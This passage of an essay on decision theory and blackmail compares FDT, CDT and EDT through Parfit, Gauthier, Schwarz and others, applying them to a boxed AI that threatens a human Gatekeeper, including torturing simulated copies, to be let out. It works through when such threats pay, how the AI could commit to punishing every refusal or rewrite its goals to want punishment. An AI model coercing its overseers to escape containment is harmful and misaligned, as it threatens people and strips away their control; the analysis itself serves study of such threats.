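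If the AI threatens only people it expects to yield, and identifies yielders and refusers with the same accuracy A, then r is A and e is 1 − A. Refusing is then better when A is above h/(d + h). This threshold is 80% for this Gatekeeper and about 99.9% for the target of Mechanical Blackmail.

Newcomb's problem can require a much less accurate predictor. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a version with $1 in the open box and a possible $10 in the closed one. Leaving the dollar behind is the better strategy once the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, because the agent gives up so little for a chance at the larger prize. A refuser risks a large loss to avoid a small one, so he needs a much better predictor. If an AI could make h a million times d and threatened every yielder, refusing would be the better policy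 only if the AI threatened fewer than one refuser in a million.

Mechanical Blackmail limits such errors because the program hurts the blackmailer as much as the target. Suppose that half of her possible targets would refuse, and that she threatens all the yielders and 0.1% of the refusers. For every thousand yielders who pay her $1,000, one refuser costs her $1,000,000, so she only breaks even. If she made enough mistakes to make refusing a bad policy, she would lose money. A boxed AI might face no such limit. If it can torture copies with little harm to itself, it can raise h while k stays small. It could then still gain from its threats while making enough mistakes to make refusing a bad policy for the Gatekeeper.

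### Whose decisions the prediction depends on

In the running example, an AI that cannot tell which twenty of a hundred Gatekeepers would yield still profits by threatening all of them. If each yielder loses d = 50 and each refuser loses h = 200, any one Gatekeeper seems to do better by yielding. But if three of the twenty switched to refusing, the AI would lose 60 overall by threatening everyone. If it knew this, it would stop making threats, and nobody would lose anything.

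An FDT agent among the twenty therefore has to consider how many of the others are deciding the same way he is. If none are, his refusal will probably affect only his own punishment. If at least two others would switch with him, refusing protects all hundred.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about a predictor that sorts people into categories instead of modelling how each one thinks. Nothing in the predictor corresponds to the agent's decision procedure, so FDT might seem not to apply. But the predictor relies on what earlier participants did, and they had decision procedures too. It is unclear whether an FDT agent who imagines his own procedure giving a different output should imagine theirs doing so as well. If he should, the prediction changes too.

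*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of evidence by their causal relation to how a person makes decisions. A predictor might use the person's age, sex and education, which can influence how he makes decisions. It might also use his eye movements, body language or neural activity, which his way of making decisions can influence. If he changed how he made decisions, only the second kind of evidence would let the predictor notice.

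If the AI's only evidence about a Gatekeeper is his job title and how earlier Gatekeepers behaved, it may still threaten him after he has sincerely resolved to refuse. Months of conversation with him would give it better evidence.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

FDT differs from CDT in more than one way, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two cases that separate these differences. In both, a human researcher blackmails an AI.

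In Counterfactual Blackmail, an AI has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code, which lets him predict its behavior perfectly. He has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost both him and the AI at least $150 million. The virus does nothing for a day after he deploys it, and the AI can stop it by paying him $100 million. He is very cautious and will deploy the virus only if he is quite sure the AI will pay.

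Once the virus is in place, a CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this from the agent's code, so he deploys the virus. But before he obtained the code, the same agent would have paid for a way to commit itself to refusing. Its goals have not changed since then, but it can no longer affect his prediction.

Soares and Fallenstein's remedy is to have the agent choose a policy before it considers what it has actually observed. The agent lists the things it might observe, considers each possible way of responding to them, and picks the set of responses that would have the best results overall. It then looks at what it has observed and follows the policy. Here the agent would lose $100 million under a policy of paying when it sees the virus. It would lose nothing under a policy of refusing, because the researcher would never deploy the virus, so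 it refuses. This is the updateless choice that *Blackmail, continued* attributes to some of the prosecutor's targets.

An agent that chooses this way can still use what it learns. "Do whatever is best given what you see" is one of the available policies, and in most situations it is the best one. Soares and Fallenstein add that the agent acts as if it could not tell whether it was seeing a real virus or was only part of the researcher's prediction. Dave is similarly unsure whether he is a copy, and the AI hopes this doubt will frighten him into yielding. But an agent that might be inside a blackmailer's prediction has a reason to refuse, because refusing there prevents the threat.

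Refusing is also more robust here than in Mechanical Blackmail, because the researcher asks for two-thirds of the damage he threatens. If he threatens everyone who would yield, refusing remains the better policy until he mistakenly threatens two-thirds of those who would refuse. A smaller demand would give his victims a stronger reason to pay.

People sometimes summarise this approach as the principle that one should act as one would have committed oneself to act. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, gives a counterexample, which he credits in part to the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the buyer, but she gets $100 off if she preregistered last year. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. She can't remember whether she preregistered. Joining gains her $50 if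 she did and loses her $50 if she didn't, so she should join only if she is at least 50% confident that she did.

Barnett thinks an agent who chooses policies can handle this correctly by treating last year's act as something the present choice does not determine. The same applies to a Gatekeeper who wishes he had practised refusing. If the AI based its prediction on how he wavered last month, resolving now to refuse cannot change that prediction.

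### A blackmailer with the original source code

Soares and Fallenstein's other case, Retro Blackmail, keeps the virus, the demand and the damage, but the researcher has the AI's *original* source code. The AI can rewrite itself after he obtains the code and before he decides whether to deploy the virus. He knows this and accounts for it in his prediction.

The AI should rewrite itself so that it always refuses. The researcher could then work out from the original code that it would do this, and he would leave it alone. But an AI that began as a CDT agent declines, because it reasons that his decision depends on his analysis of the original code, which nothing it does now can affect. If that code would lead the AI to become a refuser, he will make no threat, and the AI gains nothing by rewriting itself. If it would not, he will make the threat whatever the AI does now, and the AI is better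 off free to pay.

The AI might even pay to avoid becoming a refuser. If it is certain that the researcher will predict payment, it expects to lose $150 million by becoming a refuser and $100 million by staying as it is. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would give up $49 million to avoid the change.

Choosing by policy does not solve this problem if the agent still judges policies by what they cause. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the agent's policy is in place before the researcher obtains the code, so the agent can count his prediction among the policy's effects. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher bases his prediction on code that existed before the agent had chosen anything, so the agent cannot count the prediction as an effect of its policy.

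Soares and Fallenstein trace the weakness to a general feature of CDT, using a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because this would cause both players to cooperate. After the copying, it won't, because it thinks it can no longer affect the other player. So even a CDT agent intelligent enough to repair its own reasoning would stay vulnerable to anyone who already has an earlier version of it, though it could learn to deal with predictors that study it after the repair.

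To escape Retro Blackmail, the agent must recognise that the code the researcher is studying will make the same decision as it does. If the agent rewrites itself, so would that code, and the researcher will foresee it. The agent is then asking what follows if its algorithm gives a certain output, wherever anyone runs or analyses that algorithm, rather than what its physical act will cause. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory combines this reasoning with choice by policy. FDT uses the same reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly present FDT as a choice between acts, but they prefer a version that chooses whole policies. They think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

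### What if the algorithm had given another output?

An algorithm given a particular input can have only one output. If an agent's procedure outputs "refuse", supposing that it outputs "pay" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. To compare refusing with paying, the agent has to reason about a logically impossible world, and there is no agreed formal account of how to do this.

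Soares and Fallenstein describe one attempt, which relies on mathematical proof. The procedure ranks the possible outcomes of Retro Blackmail, which are losses of 0, 100 and 150. Starting with the best, it searches for a proof that some policy leads to that outcome. It finds no proof that paying leads to a loss of 0, because the researcher blackmails agents that pay. It does find a proof that refusing leads to a loss of 0, because the version of the agent that the researcher analyses would refuse too, so the agent refuses.

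The method gives the right answer here, but it can fail badly even on simple examples. Suppose it evaluates a program that always outputs "refuse". The method can prove that the program never pays. In classical logic anything follows from a false assumption, so the method can also prove that the program loses nothing if it pays, and may recommend paying for that reason. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the method avoids this particular error when it evaluates itself. It still requires determining whether a proof exists, which no ordinary computer can always do, and it has trouble with outcomes that depend on chance.

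Barnett makes the same objection to FDT. An agent that must start from a contradiction to assess each option it doesn't take could "prove" that any of those options has an arbitrarily high value. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians already reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Their formal version of FDT avoids the problem by assuming that the agent already has a map of what depends on its procedure's output. They admit they have no general method for drawing such a map, and call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

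Barnett's alternative is a policy-based form of CDT. The agent asks what would happen if it were the kind of agent that refuses. If it is in fact a payer, this supposition is false but not logically impossible. Its policy is an ordinary physical cause of both its act and other people's predictions of that act. In Mechanical Blackmail, such an agent would imagine the blackmailer's prediction changing along with its policy, so it would refuse. This seems simpler than reasoning about impossible arithmetic. But the agent must treat itself as choosing what kind of agent it already was when the blackmailer made her prediction, and many causal decision theorists would say it can no longer choose that.

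*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests why the right answer can look so obvious to a reader. Someone describing a decision problem from outside can compare how an agent that yields and an agent that refuses would each fare in it, but an agent inside the problem cannot observe how the world would respond to a different agent in its place.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that FDT is too underspecified to give any real recommendations. That seems too strong for Mechanical Blackmail, which specifies how the blackmailer's prediction depends on the target's answer. The complaint is fairer for a Gatekeeper facing an actual AI. He would have to judge how far the AI's prediction depends on his decision, and FDT gives him no method for doing so.

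Even an agent that reasons correctly about algorithms may settle for the worse deal. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person cannot simulate the agent but has heard that it predicts people very well, so she writes 9. The agent's predictive power makes it easier to exploit, because it foresees the 9 and writes 1 to avoid getting nothing.

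### Blackmail that contains no threat

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss XOR Blackmail, named after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how he would respond to a letter from her. She sends the letter only if he has no termites and will pay her $1,000, or if he has termites and will not pay. She explains all this in the letter.

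An EDT agent who receives the letter pays. Given that it has arrived, paying means that there are no termites and refusing means that there are, and he would much rather lose $1,000 than learn that he has lost $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because paying doesn't remove any termites. An FDT agent also refuses, because his decision procedure's output affects whether he gets the letter but not whether his house has termites.

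An earlier version of the problem, which Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail, shows how expensive the mistake can be. An AI believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can perfectly predict what the AI will do sends a message of the same kind, asking for $100 million. If the AI would pay, it receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. Including the cost of scandals, it loses $100.2 million on average. If it would refuse, it receives the message only when there is a scandal, and loses only the $0.6 million on average that scandals would have cost it anyway.

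Defenders of EDT sometimes argue that an agent with enough self-knowledge would not confuse evidence with influence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that self-knowledge does not help here, because the EDT agent pays even if he knows exactly how he makes decisions.

Despite its name, XOR Blackmail involves no threat. The sender does not harm the homeowner for refusing, so she has no punishment to carry out against her own interest. The condition e·h < r·d does not apply, because refusing does not cause the loss from termites. A boxed AI could try the same trick if it knew, say, whether the Gatekeeper had a serious illness. It would send its message only if he was healthy and would release the AI, or was ill and would not. A Gatekeeper who followed EDT would open the box to learn that he was well.

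## Whether it is rational to stand by a threat or a refusal that has failed

Someone known to refuse threats should receive few of them, but a threatener may still misjudge him or forget what he is like. Suppose a threatener makes this mistake and will certainly punish him if he refuses. The punishment is far worse than yielding, and nobody else will ever learn what he did. Refusing now would be a disaster for him and help no one. He had good reasons to adopt his policy of refusing, but it is unclear whether they are also reasons to follow it now.

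A threatener can end up in a similar position, if it has committed itself to punishing a refusal and the Gatekeeper refuses anyway.

### Parfit's island

The standard example of the refuser's problem comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two men share a desert island. Each can see how the other is disposed to act, and neither ever does what he believes will be worse for himself. One then makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, even when doing so is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and by regularly threatening to set it off he makes the other man his slave. Killing the threat-fulfiller would not help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number.

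The slave can escape by becoming a "threat-ignorer" and letting the owner of the bomb see the change. The owner then stops making threats, because another one would achieve nothing except his own death. He could have prevented this by announcing beforehand that he would ignore any such change, but he didn't think of it. Parfit supposes that the slave can become a threat-ignorer only by coming to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. There is a small risk that the owner will threaten him again, but the slave's life is wretched enough to make the risk worth taking.

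Then, by bad luck for both men, the owner forgets for a moment that his companion has changed, and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut that the other man has just picked. The refuser knows that the threat is real but keeps the coconut, and the explosion kills them both.

Parfit concludes that the man was rational to make himself someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one, because keeping the coconut was disastrous for him and better for no one. His belief that it is rational to ignore threats was useful, but that does not make it true. Similarly, the Earth would not be flat even if a false theory of rationality implied that people should believe it was.

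Parfit therefore accepts that being a known refuser brings the benefits its supporters claim. The condition from the previous section, e·h < r·d, may well hold when the man changes himself. But Parfit denies that this gives the man any reason to refuse once someone has threatened him.

### Gauthier's case for standing firm

The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view, because he wanted to show that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be to one's advantage. His first response to the island was "We are unmoved". Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) sets out Gauthier's argument. People are not good at hiding their intentions, so if someone would break promises whenever it suited him, others will exclude him from useful agreements. He would be better off if he were really trustworthy. Gauthier concluded that keeping a promise is rational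 even when it is against one's interests, because an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is worth having. A disposition to ignore threats can also be worth having, so on his view the man with the coconut acts rationally when he lets the bomb go off.

He originally required only that the disposition looked worthwhile when the man acquired it. He later conceded that the man must also still have reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. The fatal threat takes that reason away, so the man can rationally hand over the coconut.

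Parfit then supposes that, as a slave, the man would have obeyed an order that killed him, so becoming a refuser has already saved his life. Acquiring the disposition made his life go better even if he dies today, and Gauthier's revised view implies that he should die for the coconut after all. Parfit sees some appeal in this kind of loyalty when a person has gained from being trusted and now has to keep a promise, but none in dying out of loyalty to a habit of ignoring threats.

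Parfit adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, because a defender of Gauthier might say that death is no great loss if the alternative is slavery. Now the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Even Gauthier would have to agree that the man should now try to lose his disposition. If it would be irrational to keep the disposition, it is hard to see why acting on it would be rational.

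Parfit suggests that Gauthier could say a disposition makes it rational to act on it only while having it makes the agent's life go better. This gives the sensible answer in the coconut case, but it undermines the argument about promises. Someone who can break a promise quickly and secretly would do best to stop being trustworthy for just long enough to break it.

Gauthier argued that any exception to a disposition to ignore threats may make it less valuable in advance, and this seems right. If the man had adopted the less crude policy of ignoring threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous, it would have been worthless, because the owner always threatens to blow both men up. Similarly, if a Gatekeeper will yield to any threat above a certain size, an AI that knows this will make its threats that large.

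Parfit's other case develops an idea of Schelling's. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in may not save them, since the robber might kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. The robber can no longer influence him with threats, and has less reason to fear him as a witness because he is in no state to call the police. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and beats his children because he loves them. By Gauthier's standard these acts are rational too, because they come from a state worth being in.

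Gauthier accepted this, and pointed out that the crazy behaviour is useful because it convinces the robber. Parfit replied by supposing that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then achieves nothing, because the robber is already convinced, but Gauthier still has to call it rational.

This seems a decisive objection to Gauthier's general principle. It is a weaker objection to refusing threats, because someone can defend refusal without defending everything else that a refuser's state of mind makes him do. The robber leaves because he predicts that the man won't open the safe. What the man does to his manuscripts doesn't affect that prediction, so an FDT agent would see no reason to burn them.

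### The paradox of deterrence

Philosophers have discussed the threatener's problem mostly in connection with nuclear weapons, as the paradox of deterrence associated with Gregory Kavka. *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (MacIntosh 2013) describes a version in which a superpower's leader fears a nuclear attack. Her enemy can read her character, so she cannot bluff. She can make an attack less likely only by sincerely intending to retaliate.

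She wants as little harm as possible on either side. She would most like there to be no attack, but if one came she would rather not retaliate, because that would only add to the number of victims. The two sides will never meet again, so retaliating would not deter anyone in future. She has a strong reason to intend to retaliate, since that intention is most likely to prevent harm, but she will have no reason to carry it out once an attack has come. If she foresees this, her dislike of harm may leave her unable to form the intention at all.

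Kavka also devised a puzzle about intentions that involves no threat, which Gauthier (1994) retells in *Assure and Threaten*. A wealthy scholar offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions and pays at midnight, before you have to drink. By morning you will either have the money or not, so drinking will only make you ill. Kavka thought it could not be rational to drink. But if you know that you won't drink, you can't sincerely intend to, so you don't get the million.

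In 1984, Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form an intention to retaliate, it is also rational to act on it when deterrence fails. The philosopher David Lewis agreed that forming the intention could be rational but denied that retaliating would be. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires.

Parfit answered that the policy does not require those acts to succeed. The leader's intention to retaliate protects her, and if it works she never retaliates. Gauthier had defended a threatener who "sticks to her guns" by arguing that the value of her policy depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit granted that it may have, but asked, "why should she remain faithful now?"

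Suppose, in the running example, that the AI thinks a Gatekeeper is 30% likely to yield if it commits itself to punishing a refusal. It expects to gain 15 by making the threat, but he refuses. Gauthier's 1984 view implies that a rational AI would then give up another 20 to punish him, while Lewis and Parfit hold that punishing him would be irrational. But Parfit's view does little to reassure a Gatekeeper, because it allows that a rational AI might have turned itself into a threat-fulfiller beforehand, and such an AI would punish him even though doing so was irrational.

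### Gauthier's retreat and MacIntosh's objections

By 1994 Gauthier no longer thought it rational to carry out a single threat that had failed. He now compared acting on a commitment with never having made it. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50. If the thing is worth more than $100 to the buyer, he still gains from this poor bargain, so he should pay even if he could get away with not paying. Drinking the toxin is rational by the same test, because a day's illness and a million dollars is better than neither.

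On Gauthier's account, it is not normally rational to carry out a failed threat. He imagines two farmers who share the work of maintaining a lane. One wants to stop, and the other threatens to let the lane decay if he does, but the first stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave the second farmer without a usable lane, whereas if he had never made it, he would have maintained the lane by himself, which he prefers. The threat may have been a sensible gamble, but once it fails, he knows that it did not make his life go better, and carrying it out would ignore that. Gauthier admitted that this was somewhat embarrassing, because he had defended deterrence more than once.

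On this view, a rational AI that deals with only one Gatekeeper, and only once, will not punish him for refusing. If the AI knows that it won't, it cannot sincerely threaten to, though it might still bluff.

But the retreat was only partial. An agent with a general policy of making threats can compare having that policy with not having it. Gauthier imagines a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating this time may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the policy has been profitable overall, he thinks the firm should still retaliate.

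In the running example, suppose the AI threatens ten Gatekeepers and punishes everyone who refuses. If three yield, it gains 300, loses 10 by making the threats and 140 by punishing the other seven, and ends 150 ahead. On Gauthier's account, it should therefore punish even the last refuser, although nobody is left to frighten. In the chain-store models, by contrast, an ordinary chain fights only to influence later competitors. If only one of the ten yields, the AI ends 90 behind, and once it sees that the policy has failed, it has no reason to go on punishing people.

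Gauthier rules out an "apocalyptic threat", one that would lose the threatener more, if carried out, than its whole policy could ever gain. Carrying out such a threat would not be rational, so the threatener could not sincerely make it. He also suggests that threats may make sense only against people who are not fully rational, because a rational person might adopt a policy of resisting threats. This is close to the known-refuser argument, which is striking because Gauthier used to defend deterrence.

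The same test applies to a refuser's policy. Suppose a Gatekeeper loses 50 each time he yields and 200 if the AI punishes him. If his policy has prevented five demands he would have granted, it has saved him 250, and he is still ahead after one punishment. By Gauthier's test, he should then refuse. If it has prevented only three, he should yield. Since he never sees the threats his policy prevented, he would have to guess the number. More seriously, he keeps those savings whatever he does now, just as the man on the island keeps the years of life his disposition gave him. Parfit's objection seems to apply here as well. Parfit did not apply it here himself, because he had finished his reply in 1994 without taking Gauthier's latest work into account.

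MacIntosh raises a different problem for both of Gauthier's theories. Once the enemy has responded to the leader's intention, the leader does best to replace it with an intention not to retaliate. If the rational intention is the one that makes her life go best, she should now change her mind. Her enemy can foresee this, so he has no reason to fear her. Promises face the same problem. A farmer whose neighbour has already helped him would do better to form a new intention not to return the help. MacIntosh concludes that Gauthier's theories recommend the same acts as the ordinary view they were meant to replace.

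He also argues that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. The leader could arrange for someone to brainwash her into wanting to retaliate. This would probably prevent an attack, so the theory should recommend it. But the arrangement would give her an intention that the theory forbids. More generally, the theory protects her from an unlikely disaster, in which deterrence fails and she has to retaliate, by leaving her exposed to an attack that a threat would probably prevent.

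MacIntosh proposes that the leader change what she wants. If she comes to want revenge on anyone who attacks, retaliation serves her new desires and she can sincerely intend it. She will also not change her mind after an attack, because she now judges the choice by those desires. But her original self would regard the result as the worst possible outcome, so it is debatable whether the change makes retaliation rational or only makes her a different person.

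For a Gatekeeper, the more important question is whether an AI could make itself want to punish refusals. An AI that can edit its own goals might find this easier than a person would. If an AI did this, the argument for ignoring threats would no longer apply, because that argument assumes that the threatener gets nothing it wants from punishing.

### What counts as doing better

In *Mechanical Blackmail*, described earlier, an FDT agent refuses even with the letter in his hand, much as Gauthier once thought the man on the island should. Schwarz points out that the theory closely resembles Gauthier's earlier work in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a blog post setting out his objections to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which he had refereed for a philosophy journal that rejected it. Schwarz's example of the person who could escape ruin for $1 is much like Parfit's. In Schwarz's version,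 the blackmailer is extremely reliable but can make mistakes, and the target is certain that he will never face anything similar again, so refusing would not discourage later blackmailers.

Supporters of FDT say that its followers do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 and threatens ruin that would cost the victim $1,000,000. He threatens everyone who would pay and one in ten million of those who wouldn't. On average, people who would pay lose $1 and people who would refuse lose 10 cents. Among those who actually receive a threat, the payers still lose $1, but the refusers lose $1,000,000. Both calculations are correct, but Schwarz thinks the second kind is the better test of a decision theory because it compares agents who face the same problem, however they came to face it. The first would interest an engineer who wanted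 to build a successful agent, though the engineer would also need to know the agent's environment, since somebody might set out to punish FDT agents and reward CDT agents.

In an example from Schwarz that involves no blackmail, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist. He follows FDT, has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his position has none and lives a much better life. One commenter answered that FDT agents in such families are more likely to exist in the first place, but it is odd to count that as an advantage for a man who already exists.

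Schwarz also thinks a simpler way to build an agent that refuses blackmail is to give a CDT agent enough pride that it would rather ruin itself and the blackmailer than submit. It would then most want to refuse, and blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone. This applies MacIntosh's idea of changing one's desires to the target. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but he does not think this shows that FDT's recommendations are right. He also admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

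Yudkowsky and Soares do not reply to the blog post, but their paper contains an answer to its main point. They judge a decision procedure by how well its followers do on average, weighting each situation by how often those followers meet it. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other. An FDT agent still leaves the $1,000 behind, although taking both looks obviously better. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent inclined to take both will find the million-dollar box empty in 99 cases out of 100.

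They add that CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to leave the thousand if they had advance notice. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had, which saves the trouble of planning ahead. They also expect that under a correct theory it would be rational to keep using that theory, whereas under CDT it is rational to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind.

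Parfit would reject both arguments. He holds that a theory can be true even if it implies that people should make themselves irrational. He imagines a demon that rewards anyone who believes that acts are rational only if the agent is named Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. This belief would be worth having even though it is false.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the demon is unfair. They distinguish between rewarding agents for how they reach decisions, which no theory can guard against, and rewarding them for what they will predictably do. The blackmailer in their example cares only whether the target will pay. The same distinction also answers Schwarz's example of an enemy of FDT agents. But Schwarz objects that the distinction favours FDT, because a causal decision theorist can equally call a problem unfair when the outcome depends on something the agent no longer controls.

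The two sides may not disagree about the rescue version of the island. Suppose the man values his life a million times as much as the coconut he would lose by yielding, and the owner would always threaten a man who would yield. By the condition e·h < r·d, refusing is then the better policy only if the owner mistakenly threatens a man who would refuse less than once in a million times. A human owner would surely make that mistake more often. An FDT agent could therefore refuse in general but hand over the coconut when rescuers have landed, provided that this exception did not invite threats at other times. The sides disagree when the threatener's mistakes are rare enough for refusal to be a good policy, and the target has received one of those rare threats.

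### Refusing out of loyalty

A more recent proposal, Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, keeps FDT's recommendations but drops the claim that they are rational. Schmied starts from the common ground that anyone who might meet a good predictor should commit in advance to refusing blackmail. He then suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Someone who has made this "great commitment" and then receives a threat may think that giving in is the rational choice, but refuses anyway out of something like loyalty to their past self.

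Schmied tests the idea on a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes left by a predictor who died long ago. Taking the right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. If the predictor expected her to take the right-hand box, he put a bomb in the left-hand one, and taking that box will burn her to death. Otherwise he left it empty. She can see the bomb. The predictor had only a one in a trillion trillion chance of being wrong.

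An FDT agent takes the left-hand box and dies, because a policy of taking it almost always saves the cleaning and very rarely leads to a bomb. Many people think this refutes the theory. Schmied imagines a committed person who weeps, reaches for the right-hand box, and finds that she can't betray herself. He claims only that a reader can imagine someone making her choice, not that it is rational. He admits that whether real people could keep such a commitment is an empirical question.

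Calling the act irrational might make the commitment harder to keep. A person who believes that refusing is a mistake will look for a way out when the threat arrives, and a good predictor may expect him to find one. Gauthier made a similar claim about deterrence, that a leader who thought retaliation irrational could not intend it. Parfit replied that people can use drugs or hypnosis to make themselves do what they believe to be irrational, and that making themselves believe a convenient theory is no easier.

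The commitment also cannot affect anything that happened before a person made it. Schmied doesn't think this matters for people, because nobody has been predicting their earlier selves in enough detail. It could matter for an AI if someone has kept its old code, as the researcher has in *Retro Blackmail*.

### Words and conduct

Schmied quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that much of this disagreement is about what decision theory is for and what a word like "right" means. Some of it clearly is, since all sides accept that becoming a known refuser can be worthwhile. If the refuser has taken a drug that leaves him unable to yield, he will refuse whether people call his refusal "rational" or "rationally irrational".

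The disagreement affects what a refuser does if he can still change his mind. Suppose the Gatekeeper loses 50 by yielding and 200 if the AI punishes him, and the AI threatens every yielder and 10% of refusers. He has sincerely resolved to refuse but is threatened anyway. Parfit and Schwarz would tell him to yield. An FDT agent refuses, because refusing is still the better policy.

The advice he would follow at that moment also affects whether the AI threatens him. If it can predict that he will reconsider and yield, his resolution will not protect him. A Gatekeeper who agrees with Parfit should therefore make sure that he can't yield, for example by using a lock that he can't open alone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents don't need such devices, but a Gatekeeper who merely finds FDT convincing should probably still use the lock, since he may think differently under threat.

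An AI that reasons as Parfit does must change itself or build an automatic punishment before it can make a credible threat, whereas one that reasons as Gauthier did in 1984 only has to decide to punish a refusal. A Gatekeeper who knows that an AI is rational still cannot tell whether it would punish him for refusing unless he also knows how it reasons about failed threats and whether it has bound itself to carry them out.

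## What an agent gains by committing to punish every refusal

The argument for ignoring threats assumes that the AI adapts to the Gatekeeper. The Gatekeeper settles on refusing, the AI finds this out, and it stays silent because it would lose 21 by threatening and punishing him. But the AI could settle its own policy first, binding itself to threaten every Gatekeeper and punish every refusal, whatever it predicts about them. A Gatekeeper who learns of this before settling on a policy would lose 50 by yielding and 200 by refusing, so he may decide not to adopt a policy of refusal.

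An AI that commits to punishing every refusal will lose 21 on each refuser it meets. It accepts this loss because it expects the policy to reduce the number of refusers it meets.

### A game of policies

Suppose the AI can either threaten everyone and punish all who refuse, or predict what each Gatekeeper would do and threaten only those who would yield. Each Gatekeeper can either yield to threats or ignore them. The table below shows the results in the running example, with the AI's result first in each cell.

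| | Gatekeeper yields | Gatekeeper ignores threats |
|---|---|---|
| AI threatens everyone | 99, −50 | −21, −200 |
| AI threatens only yielders | 99, −50 | 0, 0 |

Two of these outcomes are Nash equilibria. In one, the AI threatens everyone and the Gatekeeper yields. He would lose 200 instead of 50 if he refused, and the AI would gain nothing by becoming selective. In the other, the Gatekeeper ignores threats and the AI makes none. He would lose 50 if he yielded, and the AI would lose 21 if it threatened him.

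If the two sides choose their policies at the same time, the AI has no good reason to threaten everyone. Compared with threatening only Gatekeepers who yield, threatening everyone gets the AI the same 99 from a yielder and 21 less from a Gatekeeper who ignores threats. If one Gatekeeper in ten ignores threats, this lowers the AI's average payoff by 2.1 per Gatekeeper. An AI that sees this will threaten only those who yield, and a Gatekeeper who expects that will ignore threats.

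The result changes if the Gatekeeper sees the AI's policy before he chooses his own. He yields to an AI that threatens everyone and ignores one that threatens selectively. The AI earns 99 in the first case and nothing in the second, so it does best by threatening everyone. If the AI has to adapt to the Gatekeeper's policy instead, he ignores threats, because he loses nothing by ignoring them and 50 by yielding.

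A Gatekeeper who stays flexible gives the AI a reason to threaten everyone. He finds out what the AI has bound itself to and then does whatever is best for him, yielding if it threatens everyone and ignoring it if it is selective about whom it threatens. No fixed policy does better against either kind of AI. But an AI that knows he is flexible earns 99 by threatening everyone and nothing by being selective, so it will threaten everyone.

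Suppose that a share *a* of Gatekeepers are flexible and the rest ignore threats whatever the AI does. By threatening everyone, the AI gains 99*a* − 21(1 − *a*) on average, which is above zero when *a* is more than 17.5%. This is the same break-even chance as in the running example, but it now counts people who would have refused a selective AI. So a Gatekeeper who ignores ordinary blackmailers is a known refuser in the sense the argument requires only if he would also refuse a blackmailer that had already committed to punishing him.

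### Why agents would race to commit

If each side wants the other to adapt, each has a reason to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what could follow among agents he calls consequentialists, a word he uses more narrowly than philosophers usually do. These agents choose acts entirely for their expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. If a blackmailer has arranged for refusal to have very bad consequences, such an agent weighs those consequences but ignores the fact that somebody created them on purpose.

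Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough reputation at stake. The same reasoning produces both kinds of behaviour, so when two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver can still steer.

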